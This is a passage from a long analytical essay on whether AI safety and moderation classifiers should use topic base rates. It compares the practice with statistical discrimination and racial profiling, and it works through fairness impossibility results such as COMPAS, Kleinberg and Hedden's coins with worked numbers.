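Like any base rate, the exercise still relies on other people's conduct, so a curious user may not get an answer because of what some of the other 999 people would do with it. Individual fairness is easier to satisfy, because everyone who sends the same message in the same setting gets the same treatment. The setting matters because it affects who is likely to be asking. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to be more willing to answer a question about medication if the company running the service says that its users work in intensive care.

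The exercise also accounts for severity. Anthropic says that Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. It also says Claude should perform some tasks even if most users mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. This follows the cost rule. However, imagining 1,000 users doesn't help much at a rate of one in a million, because the expected number of harmful users is 0.001.

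A larger weakness is that a model can imagine who might send a message without having data on who actually does. It may then rely on a general impression of the topic, which would reintroduce the topic prior without anyone having chosen to use it. Developers could check for this by comparing the model's estimates with labelled samples of similar messages from several topics.

Linder and colleagues use a related measure, how often legitimate users would make a given request, and suggest that a low frequency may be a sign of malice. This frequency is only half of the likelihood ratio, which also depends on how often malicious users make the request. If a request makes up one in 10,000 legitimate requests and one in 100,000 malicious ones, it is rare in both groups but ten times as common among legitimate users, so receiving it should lower suspicion.

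Message-level base rates also fail when an attacker divides a task into harmless-looking parts. Each part may be a request that almost everyone sends for good reasons, so its low base rate of misuse is accurate even though the combined parts are dangerous. Anthropic suggests that thinking about responses as policies can help Claude with such cases, but only a system that processes several of the requests together can detect that they belong to one task.

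## Is a topic base rate a form of profiling?

A classifier that uses a topic base rate judges an ambiguous message partly by other people's conduct. Police officers do something similar when they treat a driver as more suspicious because people of the driver's race have higher rates of certain crimes. Many people think this is wrong even if the statistics are accurate, so using a topic base rate might be wrong for the same reasons.

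Economists use the term statistical discrimination for treating a person according to the average of a group because information about the person is incomplete. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) lists employers, college admissions officers, health care providers and police among those who might do it. The theory does not assume that any of them dislike the group. In a typical model, an employer only wants to predict how productive each worker will be.

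### The economics of statistical discrimination

In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described an employer who sees each worker's test score, which measures skill with some error. The employer's best estimate of a worker's skill combines the score with the mean for the worker's group. Supporters of topic priors apply the same shrinkage formula to a statement and its topic, so a topic prior is statistical discrimination in the economic sense.

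Phelps's model can also produce unequal treatment when the groups have the same average. Suppose both groups have a mean of 50, but the test is less reliable for one of them, so the employer gives each worker's score a weight of 0.5 in that group and 0.8 in the other. A worker who scores 70 gets an estimate of 60 in the first group and 66 in the second. A worker who scores 30 gets 40 in the first group and 34 in the second. The less reliable test therefore hurts strong workers and helps weak ones. Similarly, if a classifier reads the language of one topic poorly, it can score harmless statements on that topic too high, even if the topic is no riskier than others.

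Kenneth Arrow showed in 1973 that the groups don't have to differ at the start, because workers have less reason to acquire skills when employers expect them to be unskilled.

Fang and Moro distinguish this from economic discrimination, in which an employer pays two workers differently despite expecting the same from both. An operator that uses topic priors could likewise say that it treats two posts alike if they have the same probability of harm. Defenders and critics of profiling disagree about whether this is the right kind of equality.

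### The case for profiling

*Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) divides the usual argument for racial profiling into three steps:

1. Members of a racial group have committed a certain crime more often than other people.
2. They will continue to do so.
3. The crime is harmful, so the police should pay more attention to that group.

The same reasoning leads to a topic prior. Posts about a war have been abusive more often than other posts and will continue to be, and abuse is harmful, so a classifier should flag them on weaker evidence.

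In *Is Racial Profiling a Legitimate Strategy in the Fight against Violent Crime?*, Sesardić (2018) argues that ignoring differences in base rates between groups is a mistake in reasoning. He assumes, based on arrest figures from Chicago and New York, that murderers are 15 times as common among black people as among white people. He then imagines a suspicious characteristic found in 30 per cent of murderers and 0.03 per cent of other people, whatever their race. The murder rates used for the table were chosen to make the calculation easy.

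| | 100,000 black people | 100,000 white people |
|---|---|---|
| Murderers with the characteristic | 45 | 3 |
| Innocent people with the characteristic | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that someone with it is a murderer | 60% | 9% |

If officers may draw a gun when the chance is above 50 per cent, they will draw it on all 30 innocent black people and on none of the 30 innocent white people. Sesardić considers this equal treatment because the same threshold applies to everyone. He accepts the burden on innocent people because he thinks it saves lives, including many black lives. He adds that people usually arouse suspicion by doing something they could avoid doing.

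The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumptions. Sesardić takes arrests as a guide to who commits crimes, and does not defend this in detail. He also assumes that the characteristic is equally strong evidence for both races. If officers saw it in 0.09 per cent of innocent black people instead of 0.03 per cent, perhaps because they were quicker to find black people's behaviour threatening, they would see it in 90 innocent people instead of 30. The chance of guilt would fall from 60 to 33 per cent, below the threshold. Topic base rates have the same weakness, because virologists use alarming language in harmless work, which makes that language weaker evidence of harm when it comes from them.

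Frederick Schauer, the legal scholar whom Douek cites, defends generalisation more broadly. In *Profiling, Good and Bad*, an interview with Coe (2004), he said that legislatures cannot monitor every variation between people, and that treating everyone equally also has drawbacks because it ignores real differences. But Schauer does not defend every use of race. Sesardić quotes his concern that police may rely on race too much because it is so noticeable, and neglect better evidence. If so, banning its use could make them more accurate. Sesardić replies that officers could be trained out of this, and cites research that found little exaggeration in people's beliefs about groups. The concern applies less to software, which gives a topic exactly the weight its operator sets. However, an operator who adds a prior for the topic to a score that already reflects it gives the topic too much weight,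 much as police may do with race.

In *Racial Profiling*, Risse and Zeckhauser (2004) offer a more qualified defence. They assume that race is correlated with certain crimes, and that police who use it prevent more crime than they could by other means at the same cost. If either assumption is false, they see no case for profiling. They mention a newspaper report that police in Massachusetts were far more likely to search the cars of black and Hispanic drivers, although searches of white drivers more often led to drug charges. Using a topic base rate depends on similar assumptions. The topic must be riskier than average, and knowing this must improve on decisions made from the wording alone.

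Risse and Zeckhauser accept that profiling causes resentment and damages trust in the police. They argue that most of this harm comes from racism elsewhere in society, which a police stop brings to the surface, and that ending profiling alone would leave black Americans only slightly better off. They admit they cannot prove this. Their critics can reply that for many people, police stops are a large part of what racism is. Members of a religious group whose harmless posts keep being removed can make the same reply.

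Risse and Zeckhauser also argue that it can be fair to place an unequal burden on a group if the group gains overall. Most crimes by black Americans have black victims, so profiling could in principle benefit the people it burdens. Muslims could similarly gain from a strict classifier that removes abuse of Muslims, even if it also removes some of their own posts. Risse and Zeckhauser also consider compensating people whom the police search but do not arrest. A platform could compensate users by giving extra visibility to posts it had wrongly removed. Anthropic, by contrast, charges users for some of the biology requests it blocks.

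### Treating people as individuals

Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 67 per cent of Americans said police may never use race as a predictor of crime when deciding whether to stop motorists. He thinks philosophers have yet to explain in a fully satisfactory way why such profiling is wrong. The most familiar explanation is that it fails to treat people as individuals.

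It is difficult to say what treating people as individuals requires. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, gives the example of a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store, sees somebody in a uniform and expects that person to help. The child does nothing wrong, but she would break a rule against ever judging people by their apparent membership of a group.

According to the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. By that definition, a safety classifier that considers both wording and topic would treat people as individuals, while a content-only classifier might fail to do so by leaving out a relevant base rate. But Munch and Knudsen point out in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* that the definition hardly distinguishes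 disrespect for individuality from any other careless use of evidence.

Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, bases the requirement to treat people as individuals on autonomy, a person's capacity to decide how to live. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2019), he says that respecting individuality means taking due account of what a person's self-defining choices reveal. He concludes that it does not, in itself, require anyone to ignore the information that race carries. In an earlier paper, *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he argues that it does not mean giving up generalisations.

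Munch and Knudsen describe a college admissions officer who rejects an applicant called Muhammad because his name suggests he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. On Eidelson's account, the officer treats the group's record as if it determined what Muhammad will do, although that is up to him.

The words of a post are also its author's choice. A rule that blocks a whole topic gives them no weight, while a classifier that reads the post and then adjusts for the topic gives them at least some, though it may be too little. In the earlier shrinkage example, the least reliable classifier gave a statement's own score a weight of 0.2 and the topic mean 0.8. Those weights may minimise errors, but an author could reasonably complain that other people's statements counted four times as much as their own.

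Munch and Knudsen propose a different account, based on agency. They distinguish groups that act together, with something like shared intentions, from groups that are only ways of classifying people. They think it can be a mistake to ignore somebody's membership of the first kind of group. People who write about the same subject usually do not act together, but people in an organised harassment campaign do. On this view, a moderator responds to what a post's author is actually doing by treating the post as part of such a campaign, but not by treating it as one more post about a religion.

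### When a high probability is not enough

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check ticket and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's few black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were black.

Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, grants for the sake of argument that Franklin was very likely to be an attendant, but still thinks the woman reasoned badly. Bolinger distinguishes being highly confident in a claim from accepting it, which means no longer considering that it might be false. Accepting a claim is justified if the evidence is of a kind that rules out a mistake, or if being certain would make no difference to what the person should do. The woman had only a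 generalisation, and by acting on it she risked insulting Franklin just to get her coat a little sooner, so she should have waited for somebody in uniform.

Bolinger argues that a single insult of this kind, which may seem minor, becomes more serious because the same people suffer it repeatedly. Many strangers infer low status from race, and together they make it harder for black people to have their authority recognised. Anyone who knows about this pattern has a stronger reason not to add to it.

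A standard example from law shows how statistics can concentrate errors on one party. Suppose a company called Blue Bus runs 90 per cent of a town's buses, and a bus of unknown colour injures somebody. Most people think a court should not hold Blue Bus liable on the percentage alone. Yet if the town had equal numbers of blue and green buses, they would accept the word of a witness who is right only 80 per cent of the time. One reason, according to Bolinger, is that a court relying on market share would blame Blue Bus for every crash without a witness. If each company caused its share of 100 such crashes, Blue Bus would pay for ten it did not cause and its rival would pay for none. A witness's mistakes would not all fall on the same company.

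A classifier's score is like a degree of confidence, and removing a post is like accepting that it is harmful. Bolinger's argument therefore applies when an operator removes a post that they would have left up if it were on a different topic, but it does not rule out calibrating scores by topic.

An operator can use an accurate base rate and still address part of the profiling objection by raising the threshold for removal. A classifier with a 50 per cent threshold removes a post that has a 69 per cent chance of being harmful. If wrongly removing the post is three times as bad as missing a harmful one, because its author often has posts wrongly removed, the threshold rises to 75 per cent and the post stays up.

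### Gendler's dilemma

Tamar Gendler, the philosopher who brought Franklin's story into this debate, draws a bleaker lesson from it. In 2011 she argued that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable", which she calls the sad conclusion. In her view, people must either ignore accurate statistics about a group and lose knowledge, or use them and treat its members unfairly.

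In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, Basu reports Jennifer Saul's worry that Gendler's view makes opposition to racism look irrational. Basu thinks the conflict between opposing racism and being rational is only apparent, because moral considerations can change how someone ought to respond to evidence.

Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, try to remove the conflict without giving up Bayesian reasoning. They imagine a study of 500 women who work at universities, 150 as faculty and 350 as administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start a job at a university but doesn't say which job. It may seem that you must give her a 30 per cent chance of being on the faculty.

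Babic and Johnson King reply that the answer also depends on what you believed before you read the study, and that rationality allows more than one starting point. A starting belief can be expressed as a number of imaginary earlier encounters. Someone who starts with very few gives Mary about a 31 per cent chance of being on the faculty. Someone else might think it worse to mistake a professor for an assistant than the reverse, and so start with a belief equivalent to having met 300 women on the faculty and 100 assistants. Adding the study's figures gives 450 of each, so this person puts Mary's chance at 50 per cent. Both people follow the rules of probability. Babic and Johnson King say such choices reflect an attitude to epistemic risk, which is the risk of being confident in something false or doubtful of something true.

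They acknowledge that enough evidence will overcome any reasonable starting point, but they don't say how far from neutral a reasonable one may be. If the study had covered 5,000 women with the same proportions, the second person would give Mary a 33 per cent chance. A large platform can label thousands of posts on a topic, so this reply would make little difference to its base rates. It could matter more for a topic with only 50 labelled posts.

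Even there, an operator can leave the probability alone and set the threshold according to how morally serious a mistake would be. This is simpler than the approach of Babic and Johnson King, who let the moral seriousness of a mistake influence the probability itself, which could make a classifier's scores inaccurate. Adjusting only the threshold removes much of Gendler's dilemma for classifiers, but the operator will still miss more harmful posts for the sake of fairness.

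### Why it matters that people choose their topics

A post has no rights, so a classifier cannot wrong it as an officer can wrong a driver. But the person who wrote it has an interest in being heard, getting an answer and keeping their account free of penalties. These interests are usually less important than a driver's interest in not having a gun drawn on them, though a classifier can affect far more people in a day than a police force can.

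Another difference is that people usually choose their topic but not their race. Phelps's kind of model works for both chosen and unchosen characteristics, and Fang and Moro mention club membership and language as ones people can choose. But having a choice may affect whether someone has grounds to complain.

Bolinger imagines Franklin at a Halloween party at another club, where all the staff are white and wear uniforms. Franklin comes in a staff uniform as a joke, and a woman hands him her coat check ticket. He has little reason to complain this time, because everyone knows what a staff uniform means and he could easily have worn something else.

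Choosing a topic rarely meets either condition. Writing about a war does not show that the writer is abusive, and a refugee from that war cannot easily write about something else. The fact that people choose their topics therefore weakens the objection to topic base rates less than it first seems to, and weakens it most when the topic has little to do with who the writer is.

### A topic that works like a group

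People write about their own religion, illness or sexuality more than others do, so a prior on one of these topics can act as a proxy for membership of the group. Suppose a Muslim user writes 40 of every 100 posts about Islam and other users write two. At the earlier rates of wrongful flags (12 per cent on the suspect topic and 4 per cent elsewhere), the Muslim user can expect about seven flags per 100 harmless posts and the others about four, even though the classifier has no information about anyone's religion.

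People outside the group may also write most of the harmful posts counted in the base rate. In the invented example below, 10 per cent of posts about Islam are harmful, and most of the harmful ones are attacks on Muslims by others. The last column uses the earlier classifier, which flags 80 per cent of harmful posts and 4 per cent of harmless ones.

| Author | Posts about Islam | Harmful posts | Base rate | Chance that a flagged post is harmful |
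|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 7,000 | 70 | 1% | 17% |
| Not Muslim | 3,000 | 930 | 31% | 90% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 69% |

An operator with a 50 per cent threshold would leave flagged posts up if it assumed the earlier average of 1 per cent for all subjects. If it used the topic prior, it would remove all of them, including 800 harmful posts and 360 harmless ones. Muslims wrote about 277 of the harmless posts.

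The analogy with racial profiling holds in this example, and the topic prior is worse in one respect. Defenders of racial profiling appeal to how often members of the group commit crimes themselves, whereas Muslims lose posts here largely because other people attack Muslims. Many Muslims also face suspicion from strangers, employers and officials, so Bolinger's point about repeated errors applies.

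Risse and Zeckhauser's argument from the group's own interest applies too. Some Muslims might accept losing 277 posts in exchange for the removal of 800 harmful ones, but the operator should not assume this. It could ask them, and could also look for a classifier that removes the attacks without removing so many of their replies.

### A topic that does not

Now suppose the 10,000 posts offer second-hand concert tickets, and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. With the same classifier, a flagged post again has a 69 per cent chance of being harmful, and the operator again removes 360 harmless posts.

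The honest sellers are wronged much less than the Muslim writers. They come from no particular social group, and most sell tickets too rarely to lose posts repeatedly. A seller can post again with proof of purchase. The base rate also comes from the conduct of people doing what the seller is doing, and a market with less fraud helps honest sellers find buyers. Some unfairness remains, since a seller may lose a post whose wording would have been acceptable on another topic, which breaks the rule that similar statements should get similar scores.

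Virology falls between these cases. Virologists chose their subject, but changing careers to avoid a classifier is a lot to ask. The errors repeatedly affect the same people and can delay valuable work. But virologists do not generally face suspicion in the rest of their lives, so a wrongful block is less likely to add to a wider pattern of disrespect. Patients with a viral disease have a stronger complaint because they did not choose to need information about viruses.

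An operator could use these differences to decide where to allow topic base rates. It would ask who writes about a topic, who commits the related harm, and how easily a harmless writer can recover from being wrongly flagged. The operator could learn about a topic's writers through a voluntary survey, without recording anyone's religion or health on their account.

### If the only consequence is a second look

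Most of these objections weaken if a topic prior only sends a post to a reviewer, who then judges it by its content. Bolinger describes another visitor to the Cosmos Club, who sees Franklin from a distance, takes him for an attendant and walks over to ask for a drink. All the attendants wear nameplates, so the visitor knows they will notice any mistake before they speak. Bolinger thinks this assumption is permissible because a mistake would lead only to a wasted walk.

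A second look is permissible for the same reason if the reviewer can recognise a harmless post and does so before its author loses anything. A reviewer who trusts the topic more than the text could not reliably recognise one. Hiding the post during the review would harm its author if the post were urgent, since an announcement of tomorrow's protest is useless the day after.

Eidelson's requirement is also easier to meet, because a second look gives more attention to what the author chose to say. Gendler's dilemma is mostly resolved too, since the operator can use an accurate base rate to decide where to look without acting against anyone because of it.

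The objection about unequal burdens still applies. Elmo Randolph, a black dentist in New Jersey whose case Risse and Zeckhauser describe, said that state troopers had stopped his BMW more than 50 times between 1991 and 2000 without ever giving him a ticket. Each stop was only a second look, but it was a much greater burden than an automated check that takes a fraction of a second and leaves a post in place. If human reviewers read private messages, though, the loss of privacy and the reviewers' mistakes fall mainly on people who write about the chosen topics.

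Risse and Zeckhauser think that profiling is easier to justify at airports, where passengers expect a search and see others searched too, than on highways, where a search comes as a surprise. They also warn against searching only the likeliest group, because terrorists would then recruit outside it. Both points suggest that an operator should review some posts on every topic and tell users that it reviews some topics more often. It should also apply the policy consistently, giving a majority religion the same scrutiny as a minority religion with the same base rate.

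## Which errors should be equal across topics?

When two topics have the same base rate, an operator can treat them consistently by giving both the same scrutiny. But if one topic attracts far more harm than the other, the operator usually has to choose between making flags equally reliable on both topics and giving harmless writers on both the same risk of a wrongful flag. Researchers studying bias in tests had described this conflict by 1976, but the current debate grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool US courts use to assess defendants.

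### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as high risk and compared the scores with later arrests. Long (2020) reports the results in *Fairness in machine learning*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, among those not rearrested | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
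| Low-risk label, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica called the risk-scoring tool COMPAS biased against black defendants, although the tool does not use race as an input. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. Police had rearrested 51 per cent of the black defendants in the data and 39 per cent of the white ones. With base rates that far apart, an imperfect tool whose high-risk labels are equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates.

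### Why the gap appears

The proof is a short calculation, given here for N statements on a topic with base rate p:

1. The topic has p × N harmful statements. The classifier flags all of them except the share it misses, so it makes p × N × (1 − false negative rate) correct flags.
2. For every correct flag, there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones.
3. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of harmless statements, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate.

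The N cancels out, which leaves

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two topics have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the one with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose precision is 80 per cent and the false negative rate is 20 per cent for both topics. With a base rate of 1 per cent, the false positive rate is 1/99 × 1/4 × 0.8, or about 0.2 per cent. With a base rate of 20 per cent, it is 1/4 × 1/4 × 0.8, or 5 per cent. The classifier is therefore about 25 times as likely to flag a harmless statement on the second topic as one on the first.

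Applying the same formula to the COMPAS figures shows that precision, the share of high-risk labels that were right, was about 63 per cent for black defendants and about 59 per cent for white defendants.

An operator can equalise the error rates instead, but then precision differs between topics, as with the earlier classifier whose flags were right 69 per cent of the time on a risky topic and 2 per cent on a quieter one. An outsider who saw only these figures might conclude that the classifier was biased against the quieter topic. The forum post *Appearing unfair in the wrong direction* warns against this inference with the example of a medical test. The share of positive results that are false can differ between two populations just because the disease is more common in one.

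### A classifier that never receives the topic

The gap in false positive rates can appear even if the classifier isn't given a statement's topic. Suppose a classifier sorts statements by wording alone, and any given kind of wording is as likely to be harmful on one topic as on the other. The classifier flags any statement with more than a 50 per cent chance of being harmful.

| Wording | Chance of harm | Statements on the quieter topic | Statements on the riskier topic |
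|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 80% | 100 | 2,000 |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 100 | 2,000 |
| Plain | 0% | 9,800 | 6,000 |
| All | | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The base rates are 1 per cent on the quieter topic and 20 per cent on the riskier one, as before. The classifier flags the alarming statements, which include 20 of the 9,900 harmless statements on the quieter topic and 400 of the 8,000 on the riskier one, so the false positive rates are again 0.2 and 5 per cent.

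This classifier is calibrated on both topics, and it satisfies individual fairness because it gives identical wording the same score. The gap exists because harmless writers on the riskier topic use alarming wording more often. If the topic is a war, for example, they may be reporting attacks or quoting threats in order to condemn them.

Judging content alone therefore does not guarantee equal treatment of topics. Someone who writes 50 harmless posts a year could expect 2.5 wrongful flags if all the posts were on the riskier topic and 0.1 if all were on the quieter one. The objection that topic priors make errors fall repeatedly on the same writers can therefore apply to content-only classifiers too. Adding a prior for the riskier topic might widen the gap, which exists even without one.

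(Precision is the same on both topics here because every flagged statement has the same score. Chouldechova points out that calibrated scores can still produce unequal precision. If most flagged posts on one topic score 95 per cent and most on another score 55 per cent, flags on the first will be right more often.)

### The result for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that does not depend on a threshold. Applied to topics, it concerns three conditions:

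- The scores are calibrated within each topic.
- Harmless statements have the same average score on every topic.
- Harmful statements have the same average score on every topic.

All three can hold only if the topics have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a classifier can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. In their model, the scoring rule is not given a person's group, so hiding the group does not avoid the conflict.

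A simplified version of a proof by Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, shows why. Let a be the average score of harmless statements on a topic, and let b be the average amount by which harmful statements fall short of a score of 1. If the scores are calibrated, their average across the whole topic equals the base rate:

p = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a

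This simplifies to p / (1 − p) = a / b. Two topics with the same a and b must have the same p, unless a and b are both zero, which means the classifier is perfect. In the example with three kinds of wording, b is 0.32 on both topics, while a is 0.003 on the quieter topic and 0.08 on the riskier one.

A better classifier reduces the conflict but does not remove it. If precision in the example rose from 80 to 95 per cent and the false negative rate stayed at 20 per cent, the false positive rates would fall to 0.04 and 1.05 per cent. Their ratio would not change, but far fewer harmless writers on the riskier topic would have a post removed.

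### Is the gap unfair?

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who gives every paper an A or a B. In one section of the class, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in the other, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80 per cent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | First section | Second section |
|---|---|---|
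| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that got a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in the second section, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in the first section. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the first section, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Filbert can complain that his grade was wrong, but not that the teacher was unfair to his section.

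A writer on a risky topic has a somewhat better complaint than Filbert. She knows before posting that her post is harmless, and she can see that harmless posts are removed more often on her topic than on others. But a classifier like the one in the example would give the same words the same score on any topic, so switching topics would help her only if it let her use milder words. The classifier penalises the language her subject requires. That may be a serious burden for a refugee writing about a war, but it isn't prejudice against the topic.

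Long also argues that requiring equal false positive rates leads to bad policies. Suppose officials gave cash payments to people with a high risk of rearrest. To equalise false positive rates, they would have to require a higher risk score for black people than for white people. Similarly, a platform that offered crisis support to users who seemed suicidal would have to offer it less readily on the topics where more people needed it.

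He accepts that the false positive rate can matter indirectly. Wrongful detentions may do more damage in a community that already suffers many of them, which would justify a higher threshold there. A gap in false positive rates can also be a symptom of miscalibration. Chouldechova's work gives another reason to measure the gap. If everyone labelled high-risk gets the same extra penalty, harmless members of the group with the higher false positive rate are penalized more on average, and the difference equals the penalty multiplied by the gap. If an operator suspends accounts after wrongful flags, the difference in suspensions would also be proportional to the gap.

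### Coins in two rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) defends calibration with a case in which nobody could be a victim of bias. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent. In the table, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

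| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Share that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and could not make better predictions, yet its precision and both its error rates differ from room to room. It also violates every other statistical criterion that Hedden considers, except calibration. He concludes that none of the criteria it violates is necessary for fairness.

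The base rates are equal here, so they cannot explain the gaps, which arise because Room A has clearer cases. Similarly, a moderation classifier will have lower error rates on a topic where most abuse is blatant than on one full of irony. A riskier topic can have the lower false positive rate if its harmful posts are obvious enough, so Long overstates the case in claiming that a calibrated tool with one threshold always produces more false positives in the group with the higher base rate.

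Hedden also considers coins without labels. Suppose everyone in one room has a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads and everyone in the other has a coin with a 30 per cent chance. Calibrated predictions must then depend on the room. Hedden thinks this may be a true dilemma, but if he had to choose, he would drop the requirement to ignore people's groups. Operators face the same choice when an ambiguous phrase is harmful 10 per cent of the time on one topic and 30 per cent on another. Calibration by topic then requires different scores for the same phrase, so Hedden's argument supports using topic base rates in such cases.

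*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Hertweck and three colleagues, who argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that the label on each coin in Hedden's example describes that coin, while a classifier's score for a post depends on what it learned from other people's posts. The coin example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but it does not settle whether it is fair to score people by other people's conduct.

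### Why error rates may still matter

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that equal accuracy mainly concerns what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do. She describes a doctor who recommends rabies treatment for a baby after the family finds a bat in the house. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but missing a case would be fatal. Two people can therefore face the same probability and deserve different decisions, as the cost rule implies.

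Hellman looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate because it can indicate how seriously a decision-maker takes each kind of error. A court that required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants, but only a balance of probabilities to convict black defendants, would wrongly convict more black people and wrongly acquit more white people. A difference in the ratio between groups can be evidence of such a double standard.

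Hellman admits that the ratio can also be misleading. In the example with three kinds of wording, it is 0.01 on the quieter topic and 0.25 on the riskier one, although the operator uses the same threshold for both. She therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

An investigator should first check whether the base rates are accurate. Arrest records reflect police practice as well as crime, and labels on posts can reflect the habits of the people who assign them. If a difference is accurate, the investigator should also ask what caused it. Hellman describes a parole board that keeps prisoners in jail longer because childhood abuse made them more likely to reoffend, and calls this compounding injustice. In the earlier example of posts about Islam, a platform that removed more of Muslims' posts because outsiders attacked Muslims would also add to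 the harm.

Hellman disagrees with the legal scholar Aziz Huq about whose interests to compare. Like Risse and Zeckhauser, Huq would count the benefits to everyone in a minority group, including people whom the tool protects from crime. Hellman compares only the people whom the tool scores. On her view, a writer whose harmless post was removed could have a complaint even if strict moderation helped the group as a whole.

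Hellman would prefer to make tools more accurate, even if they must use race to do so. For example, if unstable housing predicted reoffending among white defendants but not among black defendants, a tool that knew a defendant's race could ignore housing for black defendants. A safety classifier could similarly use topic to learn that "transmissible" is weak evidence of harm in virology and stronger evidence elsewhere. Supporters of content-only judgement could accept this, since the classifier would not treat a statement as more suspicious just because it was about virology.

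### Comparing average scores with base rates

Eva's group condition, which he calls base rate tracking, requires the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. If one topic has a base rate of 1 per cent and another has 20 per cent, the second topic's average score should be 19 points higher. A larger gap would exaggerate the difference between the topics, and a smaller one would understate it.

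The classifier in the example passes the test exactly, with average scores of 1 and 20 per cent. Counting the topic twice would usually make a classifier fail, because it pushes the average scores apart. An operator needs only the scores and a labelled sample from each topic to run the test.

Stewart and colleagues prove that every calibrated classifier satisfies base rate tracking, but a classifier can satisfy it without being calibrated. For example, a classifier that gave the two topics average scores of 11 and 30 per cent would pass, although both averages are 10 points too high. The error is much more serious on the topic with the lower base rate, where it makes the risk look 11 times as high as it is. Eva also suggests a version that compares ratios instead of differences, which would detect this error and is better suited to rare harms.

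Base rate tracking is also subject to the impossibility result. Stewart and colleagues prove that neither version can hold when average scores are equal across topics both for harmless statements and for harmful ones, except in the two cases Kleinberg and colleagues identified. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a different condition called Spanning. Calibration implies Spanning, which can hold together with both equalities in less restrictive circumstances.

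### Does fairness require calibration?

Some philosophers deny that fairness requires calibration either. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

A hypothetical employer gives every applicant a test that 80 per cent of qualified people and 20 per cent of unqualified people pass. Half the applicants from one group are qualified, compared with a fifth from another. Among those who pass, 80 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second are qualified. Despite this difference, few people would call the employer unfair for giving everyone the same test and pass mark. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* develops this argument but limits it to miscalibration that results from different base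 rates.

This is a useful argument for the content-only view. If it is right, a classifier that judges every statement the same way regardless of topic isn't unfair merely because its scores are too high on topics where harmful statements are rare and too low on topics where they are common.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that uncalibrated scores can be discriminatory but aren't always. Under their definition, a discriminatory practice usually leaves members of a socially important group, such as a race or religion, worse off than others. They describe a recommendation system whose uncalibrated scores put a group at such a disadvantage, and another case in which uncalibrated scores leave no group worse off because the error rates are equal. On their view, poor calibration on posts about a religion could be discriminatory, but poor calibration on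 posts about concert tickets probably would not be.

Long would reply that miscalibration exposes one group to a greater risk of error. If a score of 8 meant an 80 per cent chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60 per cent for black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with that score would be wrong about black defendants twice as often as about white defendants. A content-only classifier puts writers on quiet topics in a similar position. In the earlier two-topic example, acting on flags from the quieter topic removed 400 harmless posts to catch eight harmful ones. Even if that isn't unfair, it is a poor policy unless the harm is severe.

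But good calibration on each topic doesn't show that a classifier uses the content of each statement. Suppose 20 per cent of statements on one topic are harmful, and 1 per cent on another. A classifier that scored every statement at its topic's rate would be perfectly calibrated by topic. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it would block every statement on the riskier topic, including the 80 per cent that are harmless.

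### Raising the threshold on the riskier topic

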